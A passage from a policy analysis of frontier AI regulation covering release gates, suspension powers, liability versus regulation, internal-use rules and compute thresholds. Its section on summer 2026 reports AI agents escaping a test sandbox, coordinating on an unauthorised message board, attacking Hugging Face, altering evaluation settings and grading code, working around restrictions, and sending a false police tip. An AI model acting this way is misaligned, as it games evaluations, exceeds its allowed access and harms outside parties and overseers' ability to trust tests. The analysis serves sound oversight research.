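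Most companies would choose to test in parallel, but they might not fully manage it, because the engineers who know a model best have to answer the evaluators' questions and the tests need chips. If testing took up a tenth of a company's research capacity for 30 days out of every 90, the company would lose about 3 percent of that capacity overall. Failed tests could slow research more. If one model in five failed and the research team needed 20 days to repair it, the average cycle would lengthen by four days, to 94, and the company would finish 3.9 models a year instead of 4.1.

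A longer delay before release would affect customers before it affected researchers. Under the 90-day delay in the shelved White House draft, each model would reach the public on the day the company finished its successor. Research could still go at full speed, but outsiders would always be using a model one generation behind the company's latest.

Some proposals would deliberately tie research to release. Brinton wants to bar developers from using models in their own research and development until those models are publicly released. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, of perhaps 60 days, before a developer can use a new model to train its successor. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start that period only when the public gets the model. Patel reasons that a model too risky for the public is certainly too risky for building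 more powerful AI.

In the example, Brinton's rule would keep a new model out of research for the 30 days of the gate. If a 60-day wait began when the model was finished, it would overlap with the gate, and the gate would add no further delay. Under Patel's version, the wait would begin at release, after the gate, so researchers would get the model after 90 days, just as the company finished the next one. A legislature that doesn't want a gate to slow research therefore has to check which periods in other laws start at release.

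### Late sales and late lessons

Delaying releases can shrink a growing company's research budget, and the effect is larger the faster the company grows. Suppose sales double every year and all of that growth comes from new models. A rule that delays every release by 30 days would keep sales 30 days behind where they would otherwise be, or about 5.5 percent lower on any given date. If sales pay for half of the company's research and investors pay for the rest, the research budget would be nearly 3 percent smaller. At a growth rate of 45 percent a quarter, which Anthropic reached in the third quarter of 2026, sales would be about 11 percent lower and the research budget almost 6 percent smaller.

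These figures are probably too high, because some growth comes from new customers for old models. For a month, the company can also run experiments on the chips it would have used to serve the new model, which could speed research up a little. A short delay would hardly affect a laboratory that can borrow against future sales, but one that pays for chips out of this month's income would have to cut something.

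Developers also learn things from users that their own staff miss. Users bring unusual problems, complain about bad answers and find ways around safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 within days of its release. In the 90-day cycle, a developer without a gate has 90 days to learn from one model's users before it finishes the next. A 30-day gate leaves 60 days, and a 90-day gate leaves none. Employees can supply some of this experience, particularly in programming, where they are heavy users themselves, but they are less able to show how a model behaves in a hospital or a bank.

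Expecting a rule can change how developers do research more than the wait itself does. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test each checkpoint, a saved version of a model in training, for a fixed period before staff use it for other work. annawang decided against also blocking the training of the next checkpoint, arguing that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that improvements in methods would accumulate during the wait, leading to a larger jump afterward. Requiring tests before release creates the same incentive. A company that has to pass a 30-day test for each model may release fewer, larger updates, which would give evaluators fewer chances to notice a dangerous trend.

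Companies might also stop releasing their best models. Patel thinks releasing ever more advanced models might become very unpopular, and laboratories might then fear a strong government reaction if they continued. Strict rules on release would give them another reason to keep models internal. Research would then continue, perhaps faster than before, but the public would know less about it.

### A small chance of suspension

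A suspension power affects investment even in years when nobody uses it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a suspension that stops all of a developer's sales. If it lasts 18 days, like the one in June 2026, the expected loss is about a quarter of one percent of a year's revenue. If it lasts 135 days, as the first two orders under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could, the expected loss is just under 2 percent, and a large company can absorb either loss.

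A small company may not survive 135 days without income, in which case the average is misleading. An investor who wants a 20 percent return, and sees a 5 percent chance that a suspension will wipe out the company, needs a return of just over 26 percent if the company survives. Some projects that were worth funding when the required return was 20 percent will not be worth funding at 26 percent.

Maldonado argues that buyers make a similar calculation. She expects that after June careful buyers will split work between suppliers, pay for backups and hesitate to use the most capable American models in critical operations. She calls the uncertainty "a standing risk premium on frontier AI", but does not estimate its size. Her account suggests that the premium comes largely from the lack of published rules.

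Even without a suspension law, investors would face the risk of suspensions, because officials needed no new law for their measures of June 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls those measures a de facto licensing scheme. A statute with a clear trigger and a time limit might make investment safer than it is now, provided that it replaced the improvised powers. If officials kept those powers alongside the statute, investors would have to account for the risk from each.

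### What the measurements of 2026 can detect

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the most detailed measurement of research speed at a frontier developer. It estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

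The period of rapid progress includes the June suspension, so the suspension did not stop the acceleration, though it could have slowed it. Even if all research at Anthropic had ceased for 18 days, the company would have lost only about 5 percent of a year's progress, and METR would have measured a speed-up of 1.9 where it might otherwise have found 2. The estimated range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show that difference. The public also cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

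The data do show that releases are a poor measure of research. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The data on internal models rule this out. A gate on releases could therefore make AI development appear to slow when only the releases had slowed.

METR did not set out to test the effect of a rule. That would require comparing similar developers under different rules, or the same developer before and after a binding rule on release, and the United States has no such rule to study. Older industries offer better comparisons, though their products are not much like AI.

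### Drugs after 1962

Opponents of gates most readily cite drug approval. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found within 180 days that the company had not shown the drug to be safe. Amendments passed that year removed the time limit, required companies to prove that each drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

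The number of new drugs then fell by more than half. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 drugs a year with new chemical formulas from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the new law, he built a statistical model of the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted each year's new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

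He supported this with a comparison to Britain. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Relative to Britain, the American total fell by 54 percent. Peltzman thinks this understates the damage, because British firms that sold in the United States also had to comply with the American law and may have abandoned some drugs as a result.

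The decline in new drug introductions is better established than the estimate that the amendments caused all of it. Peltzman fitted his model to only 15 yearly observations, and introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. His model attributes that drop to changes in the drug market, but it was fitted to those same years, so its match with them is weak evidence for that explanation. Introductions also declined in other countries. The British comparison accounts for that better than the model does, and it still shows a large effect.

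Because a count of drugs does not measure their value, Peltzman also estimated what patients lost and gained. He concluded that the useful drugs they missed were worth far more than the money they saved on useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. These estimates left out the amendments' effect on safety. The speed of approval still matters a great deal to the balance. Fast authorisation of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, for example, saved lives and let economies reopen.

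For AI, the contrast between the two drug laws is the most useful part of this history. Under the older law, which limited safety reviews to 180 days, American companies introduced around 40 new drugs a year, and the FDA still kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the market. The large decline in new drugs came after the 1962 amendments, which set no deadline, required a new kind of proof and regulated the research itself. The framework in which CAISI tests a model but cannot delay it past a deadline resembles the older law. A licence that the government could withhold for as long as it had doubts would be closer to the 1962 amendments.

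The size of the effect does not carry over to AI, because a drug company can do little with an unapproved drug except test it. An AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, so a gate removes less of the model's value. Clinical trials also take years, while the AI gates under discussion take weeks. Peltzman's evidence is still relevant to how companies plan. Before 1962, drug companies spent about two years developing a drug and chose which ones to start based on expected sales. In the mid-1960s, American companies also appear to have tested fewer new compounds on people. If that decline was real, a rule on sales had reduced the research that precedes sales.

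### Devices, apps and a grounded aircraft

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared approval times for high-risk medical devices and found that the pioneer in a new category waited 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer than the companies that followed it. She estimated that this delay cost upwards of 7 percent of the total cost of bringing the device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval became faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers.

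This finding carries over to AI better than the drug evidence does. The first model with a new and dangerous ability is the one that most needs review, and evaluators will have no established test for that ability. If a 30-day gate ran 34 percent longer for such a model, it would take about 40 days. Publishing the evaluation methods would shorten the wait for later developers, but section 8 of the FRONTIER Act unfortunately gives the Secretary of Commerce a reason not to publish any.

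Privacy law affected a much larger number of products. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared because of the law and that the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, the researchers estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

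Under the GDPR, developers can publish an app without asking for approval, but the law raised the cost of offering any app, which matters most when a product earns very little. Such costs would not lead a company to withdraw a frontier model that brings in hundreds of millions of dollars, and the bills of 2026 mostly exempt small developers. The app evidence is more relevant to the many specialised versions of a model that a company might offer. If each version needed its own approval, the company would probably drop those with few customers, with little effect on its main research.

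Aviation regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people, and American authorities did not let it fly again until November 2020. Although the 737 MAX was Boeing's best-selling aircraft, the company's research and development spending barely changed in the first year, going from about $3.3 billion in 2018 to $3.2 billion in 2019. But in January 2020 its new chief executive ordered the company to start over on its plans for a midsize airliner. Research and development spending fell to about $2.5 billion that year, but the pandemic had also hit the airlines, so the grounding cannot explain the whole cut.

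Boeing is a single case with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence, but its experience suggests that a suspension affects current research less than it affects the decision to start the next large project. An AI developer makes such decisions every few months rather than every decade or so, so the effect could appear sooner. Boeing's grounding also followed crashes that killed 346 people and would have damaged the company's reputation even if regulators had not acted, so some of the losses that appear to come from the suspension came from the crashes.

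### Whether control raises trust and investment

Some supporters of shutdown duties expect the duties to speed up AI. Mark Beall's remark about brakes is part of a broader claim in the release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, that control systems are how "every transformative technology earned the trust to scale". More trust would bring more customers, more revenue and then more research. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft law (Ball, 2025), similarly states in its opening findings that disclosure by the largest developers will "accelerate AI adoption".

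Neither document offers evidence. The release cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down, but people who support that ability would not necessarily buy more AI products if it existed. Better evidence would show whether companies that had refused to use AI agents began using them after a supplier added tested controls, and whether they paid more for agents with those controls.

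Peltzman gives a plausible economic reason to expect such an effect in a footnote, before testing whether it held for drugs. If many of the drugs on sale were useless, buyers would value an independent judgment of which ones work. A private tester would struggle to supply it, because people who had not paid could learn the results, and doctors would distrust a tester paid by the drug companies. A government test could solve both problems and raise demand by more than it cost, so companies would introduce more new drugs.

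The same reasoning answers the objection to Beall that developers would build good controls without a law if customers wanted them. A bank cannot easily tell whether a developer has tested its shutdown procedure or only promised one, and it has reason to doubt an auditor the developer chose. But the prediction failed for drugs. Introductions of new drugs fell by more than half, so any gain in demand was much smaller than the cost of compliance. Peltzman also found no strong evidence that companies sold more of each new drug than before.

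Shutdown capability costs much less than a clinical trial, so the balance could be different for AI. The trust argument is strongest for duties like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, which a company can meet without delaying a release. It is weaker for suspension orders, because even a hospital that is reassured by the developer's ability to stop a model may trust the model less if a cabinet secretary can also stop it. Maldonado's cautious buyers are reacting to the government's power to suspend a model.

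### Rules before harm and liability after it

A government could avoid the delay by letting developers release what they like and making them pay for any harm their models cause. Ball's draft favors this approach, saying that negligence law suits a fast-changing technology better than "static regulations or licensure", and it opposes prescriptive rules on the development of a technology that is still young. Liability adds no fixed waiting period, so a developer can release a safe model at once, though a developer that expects to pay for accidents will still delay a model it thinks is dangerous.

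Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue that party, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. It is also cheaper to run where accidents are rare, because courts deal only with harm that has happened, while a regulator has to examine every product. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed the company's wealth or when victims could not trace the harm to anyone.

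AI developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. The other conditions depend on the kind of harm. A company that gets bad accounting advice from a model knows whom to sue, and the developer can pay. But if a terrorist combines advice from three models to make a pathogen, investigators may never establish which model's advice mattered, and no developer could compensate the victims.

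The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its incentive to prevent the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

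Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident causes. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. If the company must pay for all harm it causes, has assets y smaller than L, and cares only about its average result, it instead minimises x + p(x)y. It therefore takes too little care, and the shortfall grows as y shrinks relative to L. Shavell shows that a company with few enough assets will take no care at all.

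Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could cause a $500 billion catastrophe, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the probability from 3 percent to 2 percent. The precaution would save society $5 billion on average, so the developer ought to pay for it. But the developer can pay at most $50 billion in damages, so the precaution would reduce its own expected payment by only $500 million. Even if it is liable for all harm, it will refuse to spend the $1 billion.

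A negligence rule works better in this case, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens. The developer would spend the $1 billion on the precaution to avoid an expected payment of $1.5 billion (3 percent of $50 billion). The rule fails for poorer companies. A developer with assets of $20 billion has an expected payment of only $600 million, so it would rather skip the precaution and risk having to pay.

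For this to work, a court has to know what proper care is. That is difficult when, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Published standards would help judges as much as regulators. A careful developer would also know from them when it had done enough, so it could release the model without fearing that a jury would later demand more.

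Insurance can restore some of the lost incentive, but only if the insurer can check the company's precautions. An insurer that does so and covers the full harm will charge a careful company less. Shavell finds that insurance may make a company less careful if the insurer cannot check its precautions. An AI insurer could verify that a developer had practised shutting down every copy of a model, but would find it much harder to judge whether the staff took an ambiguous test result seriously. Companies whose assets fall far short of the possible harm also tend not to buy cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for losses they would never bear. A law could require them to buy it, although no insurer is likely to cover a $500 billion loss in full.

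Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks and companies can avoid paying for some of the harm they cause. For frontier AI, that supports a short test that models must pass before release, limited to the few capabilities that could cause more harm than a developer could pay for, with liability for everything else. Evaluators could finish sooner because they would have less to examine. Liability would also cover harm from internal experiments that went wrong, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which a test at release would have come too late to prevent.

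## Models and uses that rules on release do not reach

A model can do harm before outsiders get it. In the summer of 2026, models from several developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and no rule on release could have prevented this. A law that applies only from release also does not cover the use of unreleased models in AI research. If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, such a law gives regulators only one chance to control the model.

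### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. They ran in a sandbox, a group of computers OpenAI had tried to seal off from the outside world. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reports that two advanced models took part. They got out and attacked Hugging Face by combining several flaws, one of them previously unknown, and looked there for material that would help them pass the test.

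METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer who commented on the case for Newsweek, called its scale and sophistication "shocking even by AI safety-research standards".

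OpenAI's own systems were also affected. The company reported that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change an evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). This did less damage to outsiders than the attack on Hugging Face, but it may be more worrying for safety because developers rely on evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release.

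Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

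In October Anthropic reported further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

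Meta confirmed that one of its models had also entered a real company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed the same about Gemini. These cases make it hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's mistake.

Some of the models had been released and others had not, but in every test the developer or its evaluators were operating the model. The tests were dangerous because a capable agent had been instructed to attack something and had a route to the internet. A law meant to prevent such incidents therefore has to base its requirements on what a model can access, whether or not the developer has released it.

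### Why a model has no clear moment of completion

A model can be in use before its development ends, although lawmakers write as if it passed from development to deployment on a particular day. A developer saves many checkpoints during training, and each of them can run. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by writing code, running it, reading the results and receiving a score, so it is in use while it is still in training. A cybersecurity evaluation is similar, except that the developer records the score instead of using it to adjust the weights.

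Developers also keep changing models after release. They retrain them to fix faults, and they turn one set of weights into several products, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They can also make a model more capable without further training by giving it better tools, allowing more time for each answer or running several copies together. A test on release day cannot measure an ability that comes from a tool the developer adds later.

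The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, tries to deal with this by requiring reports on models that are new or have undergone a "substantial modification". It defines that term as a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, and does not list further training as an example. But its definition of a frontier model uses the same phrase for training that a developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that retrains its product every month would have to decide whether each version is new, substantially modified or neither. Congress would leave the criteria to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write them.

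Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A fixed fraction is easy to apply but can miss gradual change. Twelve monthly updates that each take 3 percent of the original computing power add up to 36 percent, though no single update comes near a third.

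Derived models are harder to regulate, because a small model can inherit much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the computing power. Officials who look only at the small model's training run would see a modest project. They would need to know where the training data came from to recognize the inherited ability.

### How four laws treat five activities

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend California's SB 53 and apply at an earlier stage than most rules on release. It would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before they use it internally, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The table compares it with the two federal bills and the EU AI Act.

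| Activity | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AB 1 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No duty | Large developers must register; an emergency order can stop it | An emergency order could stop it | Exempt before the model reaches the market |
| Testing | Incidents during structured tests don't count | Developer must report loss of control within 72 hours | Developer must report loss of control within 24 hours | Exempt, except for tests in real-world conditions |
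| Internal use | Unclear for unreleased models | Large developers send a risk summary every three months | Risk assessment beforehand | Largely exempt if purely internal |
| Release to partners | Covered if partners get access as a service | Covered unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | Covered by the earlier assessment | Covered if the supply is commercial and in the EU |
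| Public release | Covered if the company meets the cost and revenue tests | Public report on or before release day | Risk assessment beforehand | Full duties, with possible recall |

The entry on training for AB 1 is based on *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report that state officials could stop a training run in an emergency. Bauer-Kahan's office describes the power more generally, as a power to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about it.

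The FRONTIER Act applies to all five activities, although most of its duties before release are paperwork. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. Registration is therefore formally a condition of research, but a company can name its owners and contact persons long before a training run starts, and the penalty for failing to register is only $10,000 a day.

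Release to partners is harder to classify. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to a security company mainly for evaluation counts as development, but the model counts as deployed if the company uses it to protect its own customers. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could plausibly do both on the same day. The bill also lets a developer postpone its public report on a deployment that is confidential for security reasons if it sends the report to Commerce. Officials would then know about a restricted launch before the public did.

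The EU's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory and poorly describes a model's escape from a sandbox. A recital in the Act's preamble also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that using a model to design its successor meets these conditions, but a regulator could reply that this use is essential to a product, the successor.

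### Whether the Kill Switch Act would cover the Hugging Face attack

News reports presented the Kill Switch bill together with the attack, but the bill's published text is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Its drafters therefore probably wrote the testing exclusion without this case in mind. Whether the exclusion would apply to the attack is a close question.

The exclusion covers "red-teaming or other structured testing". A test counts as red-teaming under the U.S. House of Representatives bill only if it takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find flaws. The bill does not define "other structured testing".

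OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout. DHS could answer that agents attacking another company's servers had left the controlled environment, so the attack was no longer part of red-teaming. This answer is weaker against the broader phrase "other structured testing", because only the definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. DHS might say that the phrase means tests of a similar kind. But if those tests had to meet all the same conditions, they would be red-teaming, and the extra words would add nothing.

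A court could adopt a middle reading, in which other tests need not be adversarial but must take place in a controlled environment. The exclusion would then have ended when the agents got out. That seems the most sensible result, since tests are protected because they keep dangerous behaviour away from the public. But a developer facing an order to shut down its main product would have good grounds to contest it.

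DHS would also have to show that the attack was a covered incident. It killed nobody, and no published account puts the damage near $100 million. The attack best fits loss of control, because the agents subverted restrictions and, if METR is right about their motive, pursued a goal that OpenAI had not given them. The agents' use of the message board might count as concealment from a monitoring mechanism, but only if it hid their actions from OpenAI's monitors.

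The Act may not apply to an unreleased model, because on the narrow reading mentioned earlier it covers only systems offered to third parties. The text also permits a broader reading. A company becomes a covered entity by selling access to a large model, and its duties then extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model that cost more than $100 million to develop. Under the narrow reading, DHS could not stop OpenAI's unreleased model, though it could act against any released model that took part.

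Anthropic would find it harder to call its tests red-teaming, because the configuration error meant that the environment was never controlled. But its incidents may fall outside the Act for another reason. The definition of loss of control requires a goal that the developer did not intend, and testers had told the models to attack a target. A model that pursues its assigned goal recklessly, against the wrong computers, may not meet that definition. The Act could therefore fail to cover Anthropic's incidents, just as it could fail to cover the attack on Hugging Face because that attack began in a test.

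The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule is simpler. It treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not it happens during a test, and the developer must report it within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. The only exemption for evaluations is in the rule on models that deceive their developers, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. The bill does not define loss of control, but an escape from a sandbox is a natural example. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this rule.

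An existing law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, but Bauer-Kahan's office is unsure whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met the threshold. As a result, much of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies' voluntary reports. Other laws still apply to the harm itself. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A court can award damages or order changes, but the case began four months after the attack.

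### Unreleased models that speed up research

When developers use unreleased models in their research, better models improve the research, which leads to still better models. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that this loop is already operating.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On November 10, 2026, the company announced in its amended filing for a stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's estimate was of progress that had already happened. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic's threshold requires a larger speed-up than METR measured, but METR also found that the company's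 August risk report had understated the acceleration.

This matters for rules with fixed time limits. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build its first model, and each model makes research 20 percent faster. The second model takes 75 days, the third about 62, and the eighth only 25. The company finishes ten models in about 453 days instead of 900. A 30-day test before release would take a third as long as building the first model, but by the eighth it would take longer than building the next one. Evaluators who reported every six months, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act allows, could miss several generations.

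Real research may not speed up like this. If each improvement were also 20 percent harder to find than the last, the two effects would cancel out and a new model would still take 90 days. Chip shortages could also slow progress, because agents that think of more experiments need chips to run them. METR's measurements cover a short period and cannot show which effect will dominate. But if a legislature waits until it is certain, the acceleration might already have happened.

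Greater speed leaves less time to find faults before the next model depends on the last one's work. It also gives agents more opportunities to do harm, since research agents need access to code, chips and sometimes the weights of other models. An agent that could change an evaluation, as OpenAI's did in July, might make its successor look safer than it was. An agent optimizing only for high scores could do this unintentionally, by weakening a safety test because it lowered the score.

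Even a strict requirement for approval before release would allow a developer to run thousands of copies of a model internally while it waited. The longer the wait, the further the company's internal models could get ahead of the ones officials had tested. This is the best reason for the law to treat internal use as a separate event with its own assessment, instead of as part of preparing for release.

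Some existing rules have begun to cover internal use. SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries for the Commerce Department, normally every three months, and would require the licensed evaluators of the very largest developers to examine internal use. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 goes further by treating AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

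These duties depend on what counts as a large developer, and the FRONTIER Act's definition leaves out companies with little revenue. To be large, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as at least $1 billion in AI spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to provide risk summaries for internal use or undergo an annual audit. The Kill Switch Act would not cover that laboratory, because its test is $500 million in yearly revenue. Yet internal-use rules are meant to address the risk posed by companies that keep their models to themselves. AB 1 would cover the laboratory, because its test is more than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development.

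### Compute thresholds and the models below them

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations may miss many of the models it is meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also thinks public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, because better methods account for most of the recent growth in capability.

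Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But the Act's duties apply only to frontier models, so the company would not have to report releasing a smaller model or losing control of one. The emergency power in section 8 is also limited to frontier models, so Commerce could not use it to suspend Fable 5 if that model were below the threshold. The Act's ban on other routes to a suspension would not protect Fable 5 either, because it has the same limit. To suspend the model, officials would have to use the improvised methods that the Act was supposed to replace.

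The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, which conflicts with the Act's own criteria. The department must choose the level that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and chips. If developers need less computing power each year to build a model with a dangerous ability, the level that meets those criteria will fall, and the department will have no authority to lower the threshold to match. It must review the threshold at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise it.

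If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a fifth of its former level every year, no fixed threshold would cover that ability for long. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. A threshold of 10^26 would miss new models with the same ability almost immediately, and AB 1's threshold of 10^25 would miss them after about 17 months.

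*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, November 2025) argues that a federal law must let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, because Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree on the change. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake more easily.

One argument for allowing only increases is that as chips get cheaper, more universities and small companies will be able to train models at any given level, so a regulator that kept lowering the threshold could end up supervising ordinary software. Whether that would be wrong depends on the threshold's purpose. A law meant to oversee the few companies at the frontier should raise the threshold as the frontier moves, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone kill more than 50 people should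 lower it as such models become cheaper to make. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm, which fits the second purpose, but its adjustment rule suits the first.

The FRONTIER Act counts later training toward a model's compute total, as does SB 53, on which AB 1 builds, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. If a model began at 9 × 10^25 operations and each monthly update added 3 × 10^24, the fourth update would make it a frontier model, after several months on sale and perhaps without any sudden change in its abilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the Commission may raise or lower that figure.

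When a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, the FRONTIER Act does not clearly count the larger model's computing power toward the threshold. The small model could therefore inherit dangerous abilities and stay below the threshold. The Act would let an emergency order suspending a model also cover models derived from it, but it does not extend routine reports and assessments in the same way. A rule could require developers to disclose when they have trained a model substantially on a frontier model's outputs, which would at least tell officials which models to examine.

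The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars rather than operations, covering any system "developed utilizing" more than $100 million worth of computing power. It does not specify whether later training counts, but the quoted phrase is broad enough to include fine-tuning and perhaps failed experiments. At the illustrative price used earlier, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, that would be about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

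But the two tests would diverge as hardware improved. If new chips did four times as much work for the same price, $100 million would buy almost 3 × 10^26 operations. The cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $139 million to $35 million, and the Kill Switch Act would no longer cover it. CISA could correct this in its yearly update, because the bill lets it change the definitions in either direction. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is therefore easier to fix than the FRONTIER Act's, though it is a cruder measure.

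### Open weights

Suspension orders work because a developer controls the machines that run its model. Once it publishes the weights, it can delete them from its own website but not from other people's machines. Users can also remove safeguards by retraining the model, and they don't need to report incidents to anyone.

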